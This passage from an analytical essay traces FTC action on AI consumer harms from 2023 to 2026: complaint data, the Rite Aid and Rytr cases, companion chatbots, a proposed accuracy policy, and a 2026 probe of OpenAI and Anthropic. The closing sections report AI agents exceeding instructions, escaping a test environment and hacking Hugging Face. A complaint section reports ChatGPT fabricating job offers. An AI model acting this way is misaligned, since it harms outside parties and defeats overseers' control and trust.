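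The complaints that staff read in 2023 are very unlikely to have prompted the Rite Aid or Alexa cases. Rite Aid had stopped using its facial recognition system about two years before the earliest of those complaints, and the FTC had accused Amazon before the October post appeared. The FTC's summary of its work listed that post under research that gave consumers a voice, not under enforcement.

Complaints mattered in individual cases. Shoppers told Rite Aid, though not necessarily the FTC, that employees had humiliated them, and the agency used their accounts as evidence of injury. One man wrote that not every Black man is a thief or should have to feel like one. Customers of Ecommerce Empire Builders complained that their stores earned little or nothing and that the company resisted refunds. The FTC said Ascend had received many complaints and had pressed customers to change or delete bad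 reviews.

The lack of a heading for false advertising is also weak evidence that few people complained about it. Someone who lost $30,000 on an "AI-powered" store would probably report it as a bad business opportunity, and staff looking for harms from AI could have missed the report or counted it as financial fraud. So the difference between the two posts may come partly from how staff sorted the complaints.

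Another likely reason is that some harms are easier to take to court. To show that an advertisement is deceptive, FTC lawyers can compare it with the company's evidence. An automated ban is harder to challenge without the company's error rates, and the FTC's authority over copyright was in dispute. The Rite Aid settlement did address appeals by requiring the company to investigate complaints and answer them in writing, but staff did not turn that requirement into general advice.

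### Lawyers' forecasts before the change of chair

The post appeared 17 days before Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, was due to replace Khan as chair, but law firms still took it seriously. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz read the closing remark about case studies as a warning that enforcement might follow. Mintz told clients in *FTC Blog Outlines Factors for Companies to Consider About AI* that the post probably reflected how the FTC thought about enforcement, particularly on deceptive claims and on checking AI systems before and during use.

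The law firm Mintz predicted that the FTC would keep much the same focus under Ferguson, perhaps with a more modest approach. Ferguson had voted for nearly all of the agency's AI consumer protection cases, and the firm thought his one dissent, in the Rytr case, suggested where he might pull back. It said any real change would probably have to wait until the Senate confirmed Mark Meador, Trump's other nominee to the Commission.

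Ferguson's votes were good evidence that he would act against false advertising. He had supported the other four cases in Operation AI Comply and the action against Evolv. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the first charge against Evolv as making false and unsubstantiated claims about its scanner. But he joined the Commission only in 2024, after it had voted 3–0 to sue Rite Aid. Companies therefore had less reason to expect him to pursue a business that had made no false claims but had failed to test its software.

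## 2025 and 2026: the posts removed, new complaints, new investigations

In February 2025, a month after Ferguson became chair, the FTC appointed Jake Denton to replace Nguyen, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Appoints Jake Denton as Chief Technology Officer* (2025). Denton had been a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Both staff posts disappeared from the FTC's website that August. WIRED's *The FTC Is Disappearing Blog Posts About AI* (2025) reports that links to the October 2023 post began redirecting to the Office of Technology's main page. Common Dreams reported that the January 2025 post's old address showed an error message. The FTC gave no explanation. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that a request for comment got only an automated out-of-office message about the government shutdown.

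The FTC had already taken down more than 300 posts in March 2025. An unnamed source at the agency told WIRED that such removals might not comply with the Open Government Data Act and the Federal Records Act. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve records, but they can take a page offline if they keep a copy, so compliance with that act depends on what the FTC kept. During the Biden administration, when the agency disagreed with older guidance, it left the guidance online and added a warning label.

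The removals are weak evidence that the new leadership disagreed with the posts. The FTC also removed a 2024 post about AI models that anyone can download and modify, although the Trump administration's AI plan encourages companies to release such models. Who published the posts may have mattered more than what they said. Staff posts have no legal force, so removing them did not change any company's obligations.

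### Two hundred complaints about AI companies

Through a public records request in 2025, the news site FedScoop obtained about 200 newer Consumer Sentinel complaints about AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (*Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*). Officials anonymized the complaints and withheld some entries. FedScoop could not verify the complaints and warned that the companies might not have caused the problems. An FTC spokesperson said that the agency uses complaints to direct its investigations, but did not say whether it was using these to investigate any particular AI service.

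Many of the complaints FedScoop released are about subscriptions. Customers wrote that they could not cancel, that they had paid for a year when they meant to pay for a month, or that "unlimited" plans had limits. A customer in Japan blamed a mistranslated button for an instant upgrade to an annual plan.

Other complaints concern personal data. One ChatGPT user cleared the chatbot's memory, saw a confirmation that it was empty, and later found that ChatGPT still had their name and school. Another accidentally deleted an account and was angry that OpenAI would not recover the data.

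Some people described distress. A parent reported that ChatGPT made a disturbing remark in a conversation after a son's funeral. Several users objected when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT in August 2025. One reported shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat, and said a psychiatrist had adjusted their medication. Physical symptoms might count as substantial injury even though distress alone ordinarily would not. But the FTC would also have to show that the harm outweighed the benefits of replacing the model, and companies routinely discontinue products.

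Some themes from October 2023 returned. Customers still complained that they had been banned and got no reply to their appeals, and that support staff seemed to be software. Fraud was common too, though often the criminals had only used an AI company's name. Many of the complaints about xAI came from people who had bought fake "xAI" cryptocurrency. One family wrote checks for $200,000 to a fake investment scheme after a phone call from someone who sounded exactly like Elon Musk, xAI's founder. They could not know whether the voice was cloned or an impressionist's.

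Failed facial recognition checks were a prominent theme in 2023 but are not in the new file, probably because of how officials selected the complaints. A customer whose bank's software rejects her selfie would complain about the bank, so a search for OpenAI or Anthropic would not find her complaint.

Several of the new complaints also have an unusual weakness as evidence, because they rely on a chatbot's output as proof of its maker's wrongdoing. One person wrote that three versions of ChatGPT had confirmed that OpenAI stole the writer's ideas. Chatbots can make up admissions, just as they can make up court cases, and they generally have no access to what happens inside the company. A screenshot is therefore poor evidence of what the company did, though it can be good evidence of what the chatbot told a customer.

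In some complaints, the harm comes from what the chatbot told the customer. In one, ChatGPT allegedly claimed falsely for three months that a man was being considered for jobs at technology companies, and produced two fake offer letters. In another, a user of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek wrote that it had promised to keep no logs, while the company's privacy policy said it collected chat history. An investigator could check that contradiction without trusting either the customer or the chatbot.

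### An advertised usage limit and the deception test

One person paid $100 a month for a higher tier of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, because the advertising had promised usage limits up to ten times higher. The customer wrote that nearly every session still ended after a few responses because of "internal errors or silent cutoffs", and that customer support did not answer. To treat this as deception under Section 5, an investigator would have to show that the advertisement was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered to the purchase.

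The last part is easy to show, since more usage is the main thing the higher price buys. Whether the claim was misleading is harder to establish, because "ten times" means little without a baseline. If the cheaper plan allows 40 messages in five hours, the customer should get 400, and an account log showing a cutoff after 30 would be strong evidence against the company. If the log instead shows that the servers failed, the advertised limit may have been accurate and the service unreliable. That would support a deception charge only if the company had also made misleading claims about reliability, or had sold the plan knowing it could not deliver it.

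The log might also show that the customer had uploaded a long manuscript. If the company measures usage by computation rather than by number of messages, a few questions about a whole book could use up the allowance. The case would then depend on what a reasonable buyer would have understood from the sales page. An explanation on a help page that customers find only after paying would probably not be enough.

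Another Claude customer, who had paid for a full year, wrote that the plan "at the time said unlimited usage", but that they had to stop for the day when they had barely started. This claim is easier to test because it depends on whether the page promised unlimited usage and whether the plan had a daily cap. For either customer's complaint, the investigator would need the advertisement as it appeared on the day of purchase, which neither published account includes.

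### Why the numbers do not show a trend

The "thousands" of complaints that FTC staff found in 2023 cannot be compared with the roughly 200 that FedScoop received in 2025 to show that complaints about AI fell. Staff searched a year of reports for AI in general, whereas the 200 concern a few particular companies, and FedScoop's article does not give the search terms or the period covered. The 200 also do not show that those companies treated customers worse than before, because there is no matching count for 2023.

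Even the count of 200 overstates the number of separate problems, because some people filed the same text twice or sent follow-ups. At least four complaints about GPT-4o used the same template, and one still contained the unfilled placeholder "[Country]". FedScoop's article printed two passages from a single GPT-4o complaint as separate excerpts.

Some people also seem to have written their complaints with a chatbot. One complaint begins "Here's a version tailored for the FTC complaint", which looks like a chatbot's introduction to its own draft. Another, against OpenAI over the loss of GPT-4o, includes a web link tagged with ChatGPT as its source, so the writer apparently used ChatGPT to prepare it.

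Complaints written with a chatbot may still be true. A chatbot can help someone with little English or little time to report a real loss, and so reduce the underreporting that Raval measured among some groups of victims. But it also makes repeated filing easier, and it can add statutes, totals and accusations that the customer would not have thought of. A long complaint full of legal terms used to suggest that someone cared enough to spend an evening on it, but now it may have taken a minute. Investigators therefore have even more reason to count affected customers rather than complaints.

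### Rytr and the review of earlier cases

The idea that a company is responsible for what others do with its AI tool fared worst of the legal ideas behind the two posts. The FTC tested it in Operation AI Comply against Rytr, a writing service that let subscribers generate many kinds of text, including consumer reviews. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the agency alleged that Rytr gave its users the means to deceive people, and that it was unfair to sell a service that could produce numerous reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews.

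Both Republican commissioners at the time dissented. Ferguson argued that the FTC was treating a tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud, and that this risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". Melissa Holyoak objected that the agency had not shown real injury to consumers and gave too little weight to the tool's benefits.

The agency adopted their view. In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review all investigations begun under the previous administration for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", and to review its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel them. On 22 December 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order. It found that the legal complaint had not described a violation of Section 5, because it alleged neither that the product was inherently deceptive nor that Rytr knew,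 or had reason to know, that users would break the law with it.

The dissenters had the better argument on the charge as written. A shop owner can use a review generator to invent praise, but a real customer can also use one to turn rough notes into a readable paragraph, and the order banned both uses. Still, the FTC did not conclude that toolmakers are never responsible. A company that sells voice-cloning software and advertises it for fooling banks would have reason to know what its customers were doing. Responsibility is less clear when a company merely fails to add safeguards. The Office of Technology warned in 2024 that such companies might be liable in some circumstances, but that warning carries less weight after Rytr.

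False-advertising cases continued despite the review. Under Khan, the FTC had sued FBA Machine and other businesses for promising income from AI-run stores. FBA Machine agreed under Ferguson to a permanent ban on selling business opportunities and a $15.7 million judgment, which the FTC partly suspended because the defendants could not pay. In new cases, the agency accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as trained on a broad range of writing when it was mainly trained to classify academic work, and accused Air AI of making unsupported earnings claims to small businesses. The proposed order against Air AI includes an $18 million judgment.

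One new case concerned "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used AI to target people based on conversations their devices overheard. In 2023, consumers had worried about companies misusing recordings of their voices. The FTC said that this service did not listen to anyone, and that the companies behind it resold email lists bought from data brokers at a large markup while falsely claiming that consumers had agreed to the listening. A media conglomerate agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller firms agreed to pay $25,000 each.

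DiResta says the result is less enforcement against AI technology itself and continued enforcement against deception. The new cases he discusses all depend on what a company claimed. None resembles Rite Aid, where the main charge was that the company had failed to test a system before using it on customers. The review also covers the Rite Aid order, but the only order DiResta reports the FTC setting aside is the one against Rytr.

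### Companion chatbots

The FTC also looked into a harm that staff had not singled out in January 2025. On 11 September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as friends or companions, and in particular how they protect children and teenagers. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

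Some of the complaints FedScoop obtained are on the same subject. They concern Ani, a sexualized character in xAI's Grok app, and the complainants said children could reach explicit conversations with her even in the app's "kid mode". The overlap does not show that complaints led to the inquiry. By October 2026, a group of state attorneys general had gone further than a study and sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*).

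### A new theory of deception

On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply the law of deception to a chatbot's answers. The agency acted under an executive order directing it to explain how Section 5 applies when developers change a model's output because of state law, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reported that the commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 and that its main target was Colorado's AI Act.

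Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an AI company may deceive customers if it secretly steers its system's answers toward a goal other than accuracy, even to comply with a state law. The reasoning is that AI companies market their systems as producing the best answers they can, so customers reasonably expect the systems to aim for accuracy. An ordinary mistake by a chatbot would not count as deception. A company could avoid the problem by telling customers about the other goal, but not in fine print.

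For example, an employer might buy software advertised as ranking applicants only by their likely job performance. If the seller then adjusts the rankings to meet a state's rules on bias without disclosing it, the employer doesn't get what was advertised. But if the software had underrated some applicants because its training data contained few people like them, correcting that makes the rankings more accurate and the advertisement remains true. Much of the bias that consumers complained about in 2023 came from this kind of gap in the training data, and the proposal gives companies no good reason to leave it uncorrected.

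But the FTC's emphasis had changed a great deal. In January 2025, its staff listed illegal discrimination among the harms AI was already causing. Eighteen months later, the Commission warned companies about how they tried to comply with a law against AI bias.

Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complained that the agency's AI policy proposal "does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer" and ignored Supreme Court rulings on free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the government may not make itself the judge of truth, and in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) it urged the agency to withdraw the proposal.

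The FTC could have found at least one relevant complaint in its own database. In July 2025, a ChatGPT user complained that OpenAI's filters and "alignment priorities" overrode factual accuracy and that the company did not clearly disclose this. One unverified complaint is little support for a national policy, and this one did not concern Colorado's or any other state's law. The statement was still a proposal when DiResta described it in August 2026.

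### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In the preceding months, AI companies had disclosed that some of their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. In one case, OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

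The investigation seems to have started before OpenAI disclosed that incident in July (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites a senior FTC official who said that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the Hugging Face attack made them more urgent. Neither account mentions consumer complaints as a reason.

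On 14 October, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News, which reported it in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long, according to Curi's source, and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The agency also plans to make executives testify and to send demands to outside organizations, including, according to Reuters, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

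In January 2025, staff had set aside speculation about AI wiping out humanity and focused on harms that were already happening. The investigation of AI agents that escape control mostly reflects a change in the facts rather than in that approach, because the agents had by then broken into real systems. Ferguson has also criticized the companies' own warnings, accusing AI firms of frightening the public so that policymakers would build a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors.

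The investigation is also compatible with the Rytr decision. Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests cause harm by hacking someone. Rytr's customers decided what to do with its tool, whereas OpenAI was running its own models when they attacked Hugging Face.

An unfairness case would still be difficult because FTC lawyers would need to show substantial injury to consumers, such as stolen personal data or the loss of a service. Rite Aid's system allegedly harmed shoppers directly, while the immediate victim at Hugging Face was another company. Deception may be the easier charge. If a company told customers that it tested its models safely while its internal records showed repeated escapes, the lawyers could compare its claims with those records. That is probably one reason the demands cover marketing.

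The demands also revive Senator Cruz's dispute with Khan, but this time a Republican chair is asking OpenAI how it develops its models. Cruz's charge of speculation is much weaker now that the companies themselves have disclosed the incidents. His objection to policing a product's design is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face.
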